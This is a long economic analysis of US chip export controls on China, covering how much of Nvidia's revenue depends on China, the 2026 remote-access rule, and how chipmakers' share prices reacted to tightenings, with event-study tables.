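The last period fits Castellano's argument least well. Washington had loosened the rules, yet Chinese chipmakers kept growing and Nvidia kept losing sales, largely because Beijing was blocking imports. Beijing also bars foreign chips from state-funded data centres, according to *Alibaba Unveils AI Chip in Bid to Counter Nvidia*. It can therefore guarantee customers for Huawei even without American export controls, though those controls are a large part of the reason it wants to.

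Guaranteed customers do help Chinese chipmakers. DeepSeek's engineers increased the 950DT's decoding speed from 2,469 tokens a second to about 6,800 by improving the software and spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32. They might not have done this work if they could have bought all the Blackwells they wanted. Other Chinese companies can now use much of that software for free.

More orders can't produce more chips right away, though. Huawei admits that it can't meet domestic demand. Cambricon was short of manufacturing capacity and memory, so its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.53 billion yuan, far below the 6.26 billion that analysts expected, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *季度营收远低于预期 中国晶片制造商寒武纪产能受限拖累增长* (2026). Over several years, profits from those orders can pay for new factories. CXMT, which makes memory, the scarcest component, can also use its profits from high memory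 prices worldwide. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026) attributes CXMT's profit of more than 131 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 partly to those prices. That profit is over a third the size of Beijing's third chip fund.

A ban on chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while a ban on chipmaking tools limits how many chips they can make and gives Chinese toolmakers more customers. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to copy them, and that SiCarrier, Huawei's toolmaker, has raised $2.8 billion. Washington introduced both kinds of control in October 2022, so dates alone can't separate their effects. Dylan Patel told Schneider and colleagues that he supports the MATCH Act because China will expand its chip industry whatever happens.

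Huawei is also putting more effort into methods that the controls don't block. It plans to stack layers of circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. The American controls don't cover most of the bonding tools this requires. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But the first Ascend chip with stacked circuits isn't due until 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack more advanced circuits two years earlier.

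Internal records from Huawei, SMIC and CXMT could settle much of the argument. They would show when each company approved new factories, how its yields changed, and whether customers placed orders after an American rule or after an instruction from Beijing. Without those records, the best test may be the November 2026 rule on rented compute. If it pushes Chinese companies towards Huawei, orders should rise soon after existing rentals lose their protection in February. For the ban to have sped up chipmaking, output would also have to rise above the forecasts made before the rule. Any such increase probably wouldn't appear before 2028, because new factories and memory lines take years to build.

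## How much chipmakers' revenue depends on China

Chinese factories will take years to produce replacements for American AI chips, so American chipmakers could sell many more chips to China if both governments allowed it. It is less clear how much of their current revenue depends on China. Figures for Nvidia range from 2% to 22%, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Share of Nvidia's revenue | What it counts |
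|---|---|---|
| Licensed Hopper sales, quarter to 25 October 2026 | 2% | AI chips sold to China under US export licences |
| Customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, quarter to 26 July 2026 | 8% | Everything those companies bought directly, including products that need no licence |
| A bank analyst's estimate, November 2026 | Up to 10% | Revenue that export controls put at risk |
| A short seller's estimate, year to January 2026 | About 15% | Direct sales plus alleged sales through Southeast Asia |
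| Dan Ives's scenario, late 2026 | 15–20% | A hypothetical loss |
| Bills sent to Singapore, quarter to 27 July 2025 | 22% | Invoices, wherever the chips went |

### Why the figures differ

CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter, about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. This is the smallest figure for Nvidia's dependence on China, and the best measure of what it gave up when it halted licensed sales. Investors had little reason to count on this revenue, because Nvidia's August forecast of $108 billion for the quarter, plus or minus 2%, assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China. Nvidia would have beaten the top of that range even without the $2.4 billion.

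The claim that direct sales to China are about 8% of revenue matches Nvidia's filing for the previous quarter (Nvidia, 2026). Customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought $7.9 billion of its products, out of total sales of $96.2 billion. Their share had been 5.6% the quarter before.

Most of that $7.9 billion came from products other than licensed AI chips. H200s sold under licence made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, which leaves about $7 billion. Nvidia's gaming, professional graphics and car businesses together took in $7.2 billion worldwide, so some of the $7 billion was almost certainly data-centre equipment. It may have been networking gear, or chips that a Chinese server maker bought for customers abroad, but Nvidia doesn't specify this in the filing. The 8% therefore includes products that a ban on advanced AI chips wouldn't stop. It also leaves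 out chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle.

The Singapore figure is the easiest to misread. In its filing for the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and almost always had the goods shipped elsewhere. It also said that customers based in the United States had placed over 99% of the orders for controlled data-centre chips billed to Singapore. These details weigh against the scenario Mint's columnist considered, in which much of the revenue billed there was really Chinese demand.

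Later that year, Nvidia began sorting its sales by the location of the customer's headquarters instead, and it re-sorted its earlier sales the same way. For the July 2025 quarter, in which it had billed $10.2 billion to Singapore, the change raised the American total by $9.4 billion and the Chinese total by only $1.2 billion. This suggests that most of the sales billed to Singapore were to companies based in the United States.

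However, a customer based in the United States can sell to Chinese users. According to trade records described in Cingari's *Huang Is Out of the Game*, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported $4.6 billion of products between December 2024 and January 2026. About $4 billion of that came from Aivres, a server maker in San Jose, California, that is one-third owned by the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Under Nvidia's current method, chips it sells to Aivres count as American revenue wherever the servers end up.

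Culper Research, the short seller that compiled those records, estimated in May that China provided over 20% of Nvidia's revenue from data-centre processors in the year to January 2026. Those processors brought in about three-quarters of Nvidia's revenue in the first nine months of that year, so Culper's estimate equals roughly 15% of the total. But Culper profits if Nvidia's shares fall, and its best-documented example is much smaller than its estimate. Megaspeed's imports over those 14 months equal only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the year. SemiAnalysis's estimate of at least $11 billion in visible server trade in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's revenue in the first nine months of its current financial year. Neither figure includes all the chips that Chinese companies rent, so Culper could still be right, but only if there were many more cases like Megaspeed's.

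Ives's 15 to 20% isn't an estimate of China's share at all, only a loss that he thought Nvidia's stock could withstand.

### The late quarterly report

Nvidia's full report for the October quarter should help update these figures, but it is late. The company published its results for the quarter on 17 November. On 4 December, it said it couldn't file the full report on time because of the board's investigation into Jensen Huang and possible export-control violations, according to The Standard's *Nvidia delays quarterly filing as board probes CEO Huang, export-control practices*. It now has until 9 December to file it.

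Nvidia has admitted to serious weaknesses in its financial controls but says they haven't caused errors in its published accounts, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses*. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Nvidia most likely delayed the filing to add disclosures after Huang's testimony to Congress. He said investors would worry more if the company had to restate earlier results.

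Nvidia is also reassessing whether some shipments to Taiwan complied with US export rules, which could greatly affect estimates of its dependence on China. Customers headquartered in Taiwan bought $30.3 billion of its products in the October quarter, more than a quarter of all sales, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Delays 10-Q Amid Board Probe of CEO Huang*. Many of these customers build servers for other companies. A year earlier, Nvidia attributed 86% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers to end users in the United States and Europe, and didn't break down the other 14%. If that share hasn't changed, about $4 billion of sales a quarter have no published destination. Some of those servers presumably stay in Taiwan or go to Japan and South Korea, so the $4 billion is an upper limit on the Chinese demand that these sales could include, not an estimate of it.

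### What the November rule could cost

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on remote access could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites TechCrunch for the forecast but does not give the assumptions behind it. The most important assumption would be how many of the affected chips Nvidia could sell to other customers.

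UBS, another bank, assumed the rule would affect 5 to 10% of AI demand in 2027, when it forecast total AI investment of $1.4 trillion. But it thought American chipmakers would lose little revenue, because demand was strong, supply was tight and other customers could buy the capacity, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri separately estimated that export controls put up to 10% of Nvidia's revenue at risk, according to the German article *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*.

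Jefferies and UBS may disagree less than the headlines suggest. Nvidia's revenue for its first three quarters this financial year was $293.6 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total will be about $409 billion. The company expects 75% growth next year, which would bring revenue to about $716 billion. Jefferies' forecast loss is 6 to 9% of that, within the 5 to 10% of demand that UBS expects the rule to affect. If Jefferies' forecast doesn't account for resale, and Nvidia finds other buyers for 90% of the chips, the loss shrinks to between $4.4 billion and $6.2 billion.

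Both forecasts also depend on how many licences BIS grants under the rule and whether it later restricts rentals in the United States.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on 17 November that the rule would not affect total revenue because the company had a backlog of orders for chips such as Rubin. 聯合新聞網's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡* reports her further comments at a UBS conference on 1 December. She said some large cloud companies may have planned to rent capacity to Chinese customers, but most had told Nvidia that other customers wanted that capacity. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for next year from 70% to 75% even after accounting for the rule, and Kress said customers still wanted more than it could supply.

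Kress has a strong incentive to reassure investors, but her claim is plausible for 2027. UBS reached the same conclusion, and Nvidia had reported supply constraints before Washington announced the rule. Her evidence is weaker for smaller operators because she was describing what large cloud companies had told her.

### When chips can be resold

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China and had no other market for it. When the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had agreed to buy. Without the charge, its two divisions would have earned a combined operating profit of about $28 billion that quarter instead of $24 billion.

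Nvidia recovered little of the money. The following quarter, it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which added $180 million to its profits (Fortune, 2025). That was 4% of the original charge. The US government later licensed some H20 sales to China, but they brought in only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's annual report.

The same episode shows how growth elsewhere can hide such a loss. Nvidia's sales to customers headquartered in China fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $4.0 billion in the next. Its total revenue still rose by 6% because sales to all other customers grew by 24%. Few of those extra sales were resold H20s.

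A standard Blackwell server is easier to resell, but even a general-purpose chip can run out of buyers as it ages. Nvidia sells the H200 worldwide, yet it took a $0.4 billion charge on H200 stock and supply commitments in the first half of this financial year. Beijing was blocking imports, and customers elsewhere could buy Blackwells.

Nvidia's loss also depends on whether the servers have been delivered. Before delivery, Nvidia can send a standard server to the next customer in the queue. After delivery, the data-centre operator bears the loss of a Chinese tenant, although any chips it resells compete with Nvidia's new ones.

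A backlog protects Nvidia only while the shortage lasts. Suppose it can make 100 servers a year and customers want 130, including 10 for Chinese users. After a ban, customers still want 120, so Nvidia sells all 100 and loses no sales. If it can make 125 a year later and demand hasn't grown, it sells 120 instead of 125 and loses 4% of its sales. This fits UBS's greater concern about 2028, when the rule adds to the pressure on already high expectations for spending and earnings.

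Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity, also rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements before it places firm orders. If demand fell before it cancelled or rescheduled them, it could face a charge like the one for the H20, even on chips with customers all over the world.

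Some of the replacement buyers depend on Nvidia, which has agreed to rent up to $36 billion of capacity from AI cloud companies that buy its equipment. The amount falls as those companies find other customers. A chip meant for Alibaba's use could go to an American cloud company instead, but Nvidia might have to pay to rent it if nobody else does. Nvidia would record the revenue from the sale immediately, while the rental cost might not appear for years.

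### What the loss would do to Nvidia's value

Suppose China provides 8% of Nvidia's revenue and profit moves in line with revenue. If a halt ends all those sales and Nvidia sells none of the chips elsewhere, its profit falls by about 8%. If it sells 90% of them elsewhere at the same price, profit falls by 0.8%.

If someone predicts that a halt would reduce Nvidia's value by 44%, the shares would be worth 56% of their earlier price. With no resale, earnings would still be 92% of their earlier level. Dividing 0.56 by 0.92 gives 0.61, so the earnings multiple would have to fall by about 39%. The same calculation for other estimates of China's share gives these results:

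| China's share of revenue | Fall in profit, no resale | Fall in multiple needed | Fall in profit, 90% resold | Fall in multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 43% | 0.2% | 44% |
| 8% | 8% | 39% | 0.8% | 44% |
| 15% | 15% | 34% | 1.5% | 43% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 2% | 43% |

Even if China provides 20% of revenue, investors would have to cut the multiple by almost a third for a fall that large. Someone who expects a crash therefore has to explain why investors would do that, not just give a higher estimate of China's share.

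The assumption that profit moves in proportion to revenue is only approximate. In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia kept 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after product costs, and its other operating expenses were $8.2 billion. If it had lost 8% of its sales without cutting those expenses, its operating profit would have fallen by about 9%. A one-time charge for unsold stock would reduce profit further.

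Licensed sales to China are less profitable than average. Nvidia says it hasn't been able to pass any of the 25% tariff on to its customers. If a chip sells for $100, costs $25 to make and incurs a $25 tariff, Nvidia keeps $50 instead of the usual $75. Selling it to an American customer instead at the same price would therefore raise profit.

Nvidia's history also suggests that it can grow even when its sales to China fall. Customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong provided 19% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 and 9% the year after, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. Sales to them fell by more than $5 billion while total revenue rose by 65%, though growth that fast can't continue forever.

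### Other companies with something to lose

Losing the same amount of revenue would hurt AMD more than Nvidia, but AMD's MI325X is a general-purpose chip that American customers can buy too. AMD therefore has a better chance of selling unshipped stock elsewhere than Nvidia had with the H20, though customers have begun moving to newer chips.

Memory makers sell high-bandwidth memory mostly through the companies that put it into AI chips. An Nvidia server sold in Texas needs the same memory as one sold in Malaysia. Nvidia's supply commitments also give memory makers some protection, since about $267 billion of the $279 billion total falls due by January 2029. Memory makers would lose more if Nvidia's total orders fell and it used its right to cancel or reschedule.

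A halt in chip shipments to China could bring makers of chipmaking machines extra business from Chinese factories trying to replace American chips. The MATCH Act is a bigger threat to these companies because it would affect their own sales to China, where ASML alone gets about a fifth of its revenue. Those sales would be harder to replace than sales of Blackwell servers, since a factory in Taiwan or Arizona needs time to build space for more machines.

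Data centres in Southeast Asia are the most exposed. Kress said overseas neoclouds account for only a small part of Nvidia's business. However, Chinese tenants may provide most of an individual operator's income. UBS also expected smaller cloud companies and regional operators to suffer more than the largest American cloud companies.

### What the companies could disclose

Nvidia could settle much of the argument by reporting its revenue by who ultimately uses the chips and where. For each large sale, it would need to ask the buyer which companies will use the capacity and where their parent companies are based. It could then publish three totals: chips shipped to China under licence, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and products that need no licence. A breakdown of the unexplained 14% of data-centre sales to Taiwanese customers would also help. None of these figures would properly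 count smuggled chips.

BIS will soon have some of this information, because licence applications should show which operators rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. BIS could publish the totals without naming anyone. It could also publish the number of licences it grants, which would show how much demand the rule removes.

To test Kress's claim about resale, investors would need to know how many orders meant for Chinese users were cancelled, how many of those servers Nvidia sold to others, and at what price. They would also need to know how many of the new buyers depended on Nvidia's guarantees or promises to rent capacity. The quarter that ends in April 2027 will be the first to fall entirely under the November rule. If Nvidia's revenue stays on course while its unsold stock and financial support for customers barely grow, Kress was probably right. If revenue holds up only because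 Nvidia is renting back more of what it sells, the loss of Chinese demand may just appear elsewhere in its accounts, as rental costs.

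## What share prices did when controls tightened

A crash would require investors to pay much less for each dollar of Nvidia's profit, and the US has tightened its chip controls often enough since 2022 to show how investors usually react. Nvidia's shares fell by about 4 to 8% on the first day of each of six tightenings or reported tightenings. A month later, the shares were higher than before the news in three of the five cases that are more than a month old.

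The largest one-day falls had causes other than tighter controls. On 23 November 2026, Nvidia's shares rose 31% after the company brought back Jensen Huang, although the new BIS rule on remote access was still in force. This is evidence against the idea that lost Chinese sales had caused the previous week's crash.

### How an event study works

To estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price, economists use an event study. They predict what the share would have done that day from the movement of the whole market, and subtract the prediction from what it actually did. The difference is the abnormal return:

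abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average daily gain when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share responds to market moves. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of stock-index eligibility, estimates both from trading between 250 and 30 days before the event, so that the event can't affect them. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over a chosen window.

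Nvidia's β was about 2.25 in early November 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025*. If the market falls 1% in a day, Nvidia's expected return is −2.25%, so if Nvidia falls 5% that day, its abnormal return is −2.75%.

The method works poorly when investors already know some of the news. Nvidia disclosed on 31 August 2022 that the government had begun requiring licences for its A100 and H100 chips, and its shares fell nearly 8% the next day. BIS published its first chip rule five weeks later, so measuring only the October reaction misses much of what investors had already learned.

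Other news on the same day can also move share prices. BIS released that first rule on 7 October 2022, the morning after AMD warned that its sales had fallen far short of its forecast. A US jobs report also came out that morning and pulled the whole market down. The model can remove the average effect of the jobs report, but it can't separate the effect of AMD's warning from that of the rule.

Nvidia is also so large that it moves the index used for comparison. The Japan News' *Stocks Drop after Another Jarring Day* (2025) reported that Nvidia steers the S&P 500 by itself on some days. Suppose a new control makes Nvidia fall 10% and other AI companies fall 5%, while all other shares stay level. If Nvidia is 8% of the index and the other AI companies are 30%, the index falls 2.3%. With a β of 2.25, the model then predicts a 5.2% fall for Nvidia, which leaves an abnormal return of only −4.8%,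 so more than half of the control's effect on Nvidia is counted as a market movement.

### What happened to companies that lost Chinese customers

The most thorough study avoids this last problem because most of its companies are far smaller than Nvidia. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) looked at how American suppliers' share prices moved when BIS put their Chinese customers on one of its restricted lists. The sample has 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. The study measures share prices from 10 trading days before each announcement to 20 after it, adjusting for market movements, company size and other company traits.

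Suppliers' shares had an average abnormal return of -2.5% in the 20 days after the announcement, with most of the fall in the first few days. They did not fall significantly in the 10 days before, so the news had apparently not leaked much. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total loss of about $130 billion across all suppliers.

The affected suppliers' operations also suffered. Their revenue fell 8.6% and their workforce 6.6% compared with similar exporters to China. Their operating profit fell by about a quarter of its average level, but their investment didn't change significantly. Banks made them fewer term loans, charged higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods, but didn't change their credit lines.

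These estimates of operating damage may be somewhat high. When BIS had listed a customer several times, Crosignani and colleagues kept the case only if the supplier's share price reacted worst to the first listing. This excluded 17 of the 156 and tilted the sample towards companies with more to lose. They report similar but noisier results with those cases included.

The suppliers did not replace their lost Chinese customers with new ones at home or in allied countries within three years. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared those companies would pass goods on to listed ones. This conflicts with Colette Kress's claim that other buyers want the capacity that Chinese companies would have rented. But most of these suppliers sold electronics and industrial machinery, and had no customers waiting to buy. Their experience is therefore a better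 guide to how losing Chinese customers would affect AI chipmakers if the chip shortage ended than while it lasts.

*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025), a later study by three of the same economists, found a larger fall in share prices. Suppliers whose shares were held by mutual funds had an abnormal return of −3.6%, mostly within five days. Funds that owned the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns. Active managers sold those shares and shares in other American companies that export to China, which is one way a control on a few customers can affect companies it doesn't cover. The holdings were modest, though, averaging 2.3% of the portfolio among funds that held any affected shares and 8.4% among science and technology funds.

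The suppliers' share prices later recovered, according to the abstract of a revised version by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli. The funds' selling may have temporarily pushed prices too low, or investors may have come to see the shares as riskier and would buy them only at a price that promised a higher return. In either case, a shareholder who held on would have recovered much of the loss.

### Six tightenings, two easings and DeepSeek

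The table shows how Nvidia's shares moved from the last close before the news. The abnormal returns use a β of 2.25 throughout and ignore α, which is tiny over a single day. Nvidia's true β varied by period, so the abnormal returns are rough. The one-month columns run to about the same date in the following month.

| News | Nvidia, first day | S&P 500, first day | Nvidia's abnormal return | Nvidia, one month | S&P 500, one month |
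|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tightening** | | | | | |
| 7 October 2022: first chip rule | −8.0% | −2.8% | −1.7% | +9% | +2% |
| 17 October 2023: A800 and H800 restricted | −4.7% | 0.0% | −4.7% | +7% | +3% |
| 17 July 2024: reports of tougher curbs on chipmaking tools | −6.6% | −1.4% | −3.5% | −1% | −2% |
| 16 April 2025: licence needed for the H20 | −6.9% | −2.2% | −1.9% | +21% | +10% |
| 6 November 2025: B30A blocked | −3.7% | −1.1% | −1.2% | −7% | +1% |
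| 16 November 2026: remote-access rule | −4.1% | −1.9% | +0.2% | −8% by 25 November | −5% by 25 November |
| **Easing** | | | | | |
| 15 July 2025: H20 sales to resume | +4.0% | −0.4% | +4.9% | +10% | +3% |
| 9 December 2025: H200 sales allowed | −0.3% | −0.1% | −0.1% | 0% | +2% |
| **No change in controls** | | | | | |
| 27 January 2025: DeepSeek | −17.0% | −1.5% | −13.6% | −16% | −4% |

October 2023 is the clearest case, because the market as a whole barely moved on the day the rule was announced. Nvidia lost 4.7% that day, but within a month its shares were 7% above their level before the rule, about what the market's rise would predict. By the same measure, no abnormal loss remained a month after the events of October 2022 and July 2024, and only a small one remained after April 2025. However, demand for AI chips was growing so fast that it could have hidden a real loss from the controls.

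November 2025 is the exception, but Washington's refusal to allow exports of the B30A explains only part of the fall in Nvidia's shares. They fell more than 9% over four trading days but only 3.65% on the day of the news, according to SalkunRakentaja's Finnish report *Sirujätti Nvidian markkina-arvosta pyyhkiytyi hetkessä lähes 460 miljardia dollaria* (2025). In the same week, Beijing told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and OpenAI's finance chief alarmed investors by suggesting that the company might seek federal guarantees for its spending. Later that month, 45% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey named an AI bubble as the biggest of the unlikely but damaging risks to the market, The Japan News reported.

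The tightening of controls in April 2025 provides a direct test of whether investors overreact to lost Chinese sales. Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $190 billion on the first day. Its sales to customers based in China then dropped by $5.7 billion in a quarter, or about $23 billion at a yearly rate. If half of that was profit and investors paid 25 times yearly profit, losing it for good would have reduced Nvidia's value by about $285 billion. By that estimate, the shares lost less than the sales were worth, even before subtracting the effect of a falling market. Perhaps investors expected Washington to reverse its decision, as it did three months later.

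Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the easing of July 2025 while the market slipped, roughly as one would expect if April's news had mattered. The second easing had much less effect. Although the H200 is a far better chip than the H20, the shares barely moved the day after President Trump allowed its sale. Three days later they fell 3.3%, as disappointment with Broadcom and Oracle spread to other AI shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tumbling tech stocks drag Wall Street to its worst day* (2025). Reports of the decision had come out before Trump announced it, which partly explains the small initial reaction. Investors may also have doubted, correctly, that Beijing would let the chips in.

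Nvidia lost 17% of its value in one day in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable model led investors to wonder whether AI developers needed so many chips. No export control has caused as large a one-day fall, and the loss was more than twice Nvidia's worst on any of the days of tightening listed in the table. Unlike the controls, DeepSeek's model threatened chip sales worldwide, not just to China. A China cutoff would cause a fall on that scale only if it made investors doubt American demand too.

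### November 2026, day by day

When BIS released its remote-access rule, Nvidia's shares had already fallen about a third from their record close of $239.24 on 6 October. The table uses closing prices unless otherwise noted.

| Date | News | Nvidia | Nvidia's price | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | First trading after the midterm elections | −3.2% | $200.13 | – |
| 5 November | No company news; figures from during trading | −7.6% | $184.83 | −2.4% |
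| 12 November | Huang resigns | More than −4% | – | – |
| 13 November | High producer-price inflation | −2% | About $163 | −0.4% |
| 16 November | Remote-access rule | −4.1% | $156.14 | −1.9% |
| 17 November | Results, the halt in licensed sales and the refusal to rehire Huang, all after the close | −0.4% | $155.46 | −1.0% |
| 18 November | First trading after those announcements | −2.9% | $150.96 | −0.2% |
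| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading; the rule takes effect | −3.3% | $145.98 | −2.0% |
| 20 November | Report of an accounting investigation | −14.0% | $125.53 | −3.7% |
| 23 November | Huang returns | +31.5% | $165.05 | +4.7% |
| 24 November | First trading after the Megaspeed listing | −5.9% | $155.38 | −0.5% |
| 25 November | Inflation data and tariff plans | −3.9% | $149.30 | −0.2% |

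An index of chip shares fell 8.7% during trading on 5 November. Investors worried that data centre construction would slow after Democrats won the midterm elections, including in states where many voters oppose new data centres. However, International Business Times Australia noted that no customer had reportedly cancelled an order.

Huang's resignation a week later looked at first like a problem for Nvidia alone. Its shares fell 10.3% before the market opened, while those of its rivals AMD and Broadcom rose, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026). The Nvidia-backed neocloud CoreWeave fell 13.6%. Nvidia recovered much of its loss to close down just over 4%, then fell another 2% on 13 November, according to finanzen.at's *Nasdaq, S&P 500 Close In The Red But Dow Posts Modest Gain* (2026). The S&P 500 still rose 2.5% that week,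 as La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/13/2026* (2026) shows, so the resignation had not yet pulled down the wider market.

On 16 November Nvidia lost 4.1%, and an index of chip shares lost 5.3%, according to AktienCheck's *KI-Chips*. Companies that own or equip data centres fell further during trading. NDTV Profit listed falls of 10% for IREN, 8% for Applied Digital and 6.2% for Dell. Two Malaysian companies, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, lost almost 20%, according to AktienCheck's *US-Exportkontrollen für KI-Chips* (2026). These falls fit the expectation that the rule would hurt operators and builders in Southeast Asia more than Nvidia.

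With a β of 2.25, the market's fall of 1.9% predicts Nvidia's whole loss, leaving an abnormal return of about zero. But AI shares caused much of the market's fall, so this calculation understates Nvidia's abnormal loss. Early that morning, shares in healthcare companies and makers of household goods were up 0.8%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street falls as Nvidia jitters cloud sentiment ahead of results*. Compared with those companies, Nvidia lost about 5%. Some of that loss came from other news, because several analysts cut their price targets for Nvidia on the same day, as finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 16* (2026) reported. A rumour that Huang might return may have reduced the loss.

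The Asian falls are even harder to interpret. Taiwan's main index dropped 6% on Monday 16 November and South Korea's dropped 4%, but Asian markets closed that day before New York opened. NDTV Profit says BIS issued the rule on the 15th, which would have given Asian investors time to react. But BIS's own announcement is dated the 16th, and if that is when the rule came out, they were probably selling for another reason. The rule was certainly public by the next morning, when South Korea's index opened about 2% lower and Japan's fell 1.3%, according to Business Standard's *Asian shares fall as US tightens curbs on China's access*.

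Chinese shares give clearer evidence, because the rule should hurt some companies there and help others. On 17 November, AI developers' shares fell and those of the chipmaker SMIC rose. A day later, Hong Kong's technology index was down 1.5%, pulled down by companies that need advanced chips, including Alibaba and Tencent. An index of mainland chip companies was up 0.5%, according to The Business Times' *China AI stocks, hyperscalers hit by signs of tougher US tech curbs*. Investors evidently expected the rule to have some effect.

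On the evening of 17 November, Nvidia announced strong results, a halt in its licensed sales and its decision not to rehire Huang. The next day its shares fell 2.9%, while AMD's rose 5.3% and Broadcom's 3.7%, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 18* (2026). AMD also sells AI chips to China and to data centres that Chinese companies use, so its shares should have fallen too if investors had mainly feared losing Chinese demand. This suggests investors were more worried about Nvidia's leadership or thought its rivals would benefit. But AMD fell 7.7% on 19 November, more than twice as much as Nvidia, so one day's difference is weak evidence.

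News reports of Nvidia's loss on 20 November range from 12 to 14%, mostly because they quoted prices from different times. AktienCheck's *Nvidia Aktie* (2026) gives a loss of 11.8% at 2:50 p.m., CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) gives 13% late in the day, and KIOS's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) gives 13.8% at the close. Hardwareluxx's *SEC ermittelt gegen NVIDIA* gives a closing price of $125.53, which is 14.0% below the previous close. That price is consistent with the size of the next trading day's gain, so 14.0% is probably right.

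About half of the fall came after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into Nvidia's accounting. The company's shares were down a little over 6% before the report and about 13% afterwards, according to International Business Times UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026). No one outside the agency knows whether the inquiry covers how Nvidia reports its sales by country. If it does, the news was partly about hidden Chinese demand.

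But that wouldn't explain why so many other shares fell. AMD fell 13.3%, Micron 13.9%, and Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment, 15.3%. KIOS attributes the slide to doubts about AI spending, the election results and Huang's downfall, and doesn't mention export controls. CBS News cites both tighter export policy and fears that companies would build fewer data centres.

### What the rebound says about lost Chinese sales

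On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's shares closed at $165.05, slightly above their price of about $163 on the last trading day before the rule. Only the news about Huang had reversed, so investors were valuing Nvidia as highly as before despite knowing about the rule, the halt in licensed sales and the accounting investigation. Monday's rise was the company's largest one-day gain in 23 years and added nearly $1 trillion in value, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*.

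Another possible explanation for the rebound is that, with Huang back at Trump's urging, investors concluded that BIS would now grant licences generously, as Peter Harrell suspected, and that the rule would therefore cost Nvidia little. In that case, the shares did fall because of lost Chinese sales, then recovered because investors hoped Nvidia would regain them.

The return of Chinese sales is unlikely to be the main reason for Nvidia's 31% gain. For it to explain the whole gain, investors would have to have written off about 24% of Nvidia's value as dependent on China and then restored all of it. That is more than even the short seller Culper's estimate of China's share of revenue. If investors had written off 8%, restoring it would justify a gain of less than 9%.

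Other companies' gains fit both readings. TSMC rose 14% and Arm, which licenses chip designs, nearly 15%, according to International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA Shares Skyrocket 31% After Trump Takes Credit*. TSMC would benefit from lenient licences and from any return of confidence in AI spending. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rely on Nvidia's backing, also surged. Many investors believed Huang was holding those arrangements together.

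Later events give the licence theory some support. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List hours after Huang's return, and Nvidia's shares fell 5.9% the next day. An investor who had counted on a lenient BIS might well have sold. But International Business Times Australia also mentions worries about Nvidia's board, new tariffs and rising interest rates. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% on 27 November, the first day of trading after the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had paused orders in Southeast Asia.

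The shares of Malaysian data-centre companies on 24 November would be a good test of what caused the rebound. If investors expected generous licences, those shares should have recovered most of what they lost after the rule. If investors were reacting to Huang instead, the shares should have risen only as much as other AI shares.

### Whether falling prices change policy

Trump said the market's fall had "probably" influenced his thinking about Huang. Chris McGuire thought the reinstatement was a response to market volatility, and called that a terrible reason for a major strategic decision. On the same podcast, Schneider said this was the first time an AI policy had frightened investors enough to make politicians reverse course. He expects more such reversals, because AI is unpopular with voters but supports the stock market.

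However, politicians reversed Nvidia's choice of chief executive. They did not change the remote-access rule, and congressional leaders later backed three more chip bills. The market may still have weakened the rule less visibly, if BIS approves applications it would otherwise have refused.

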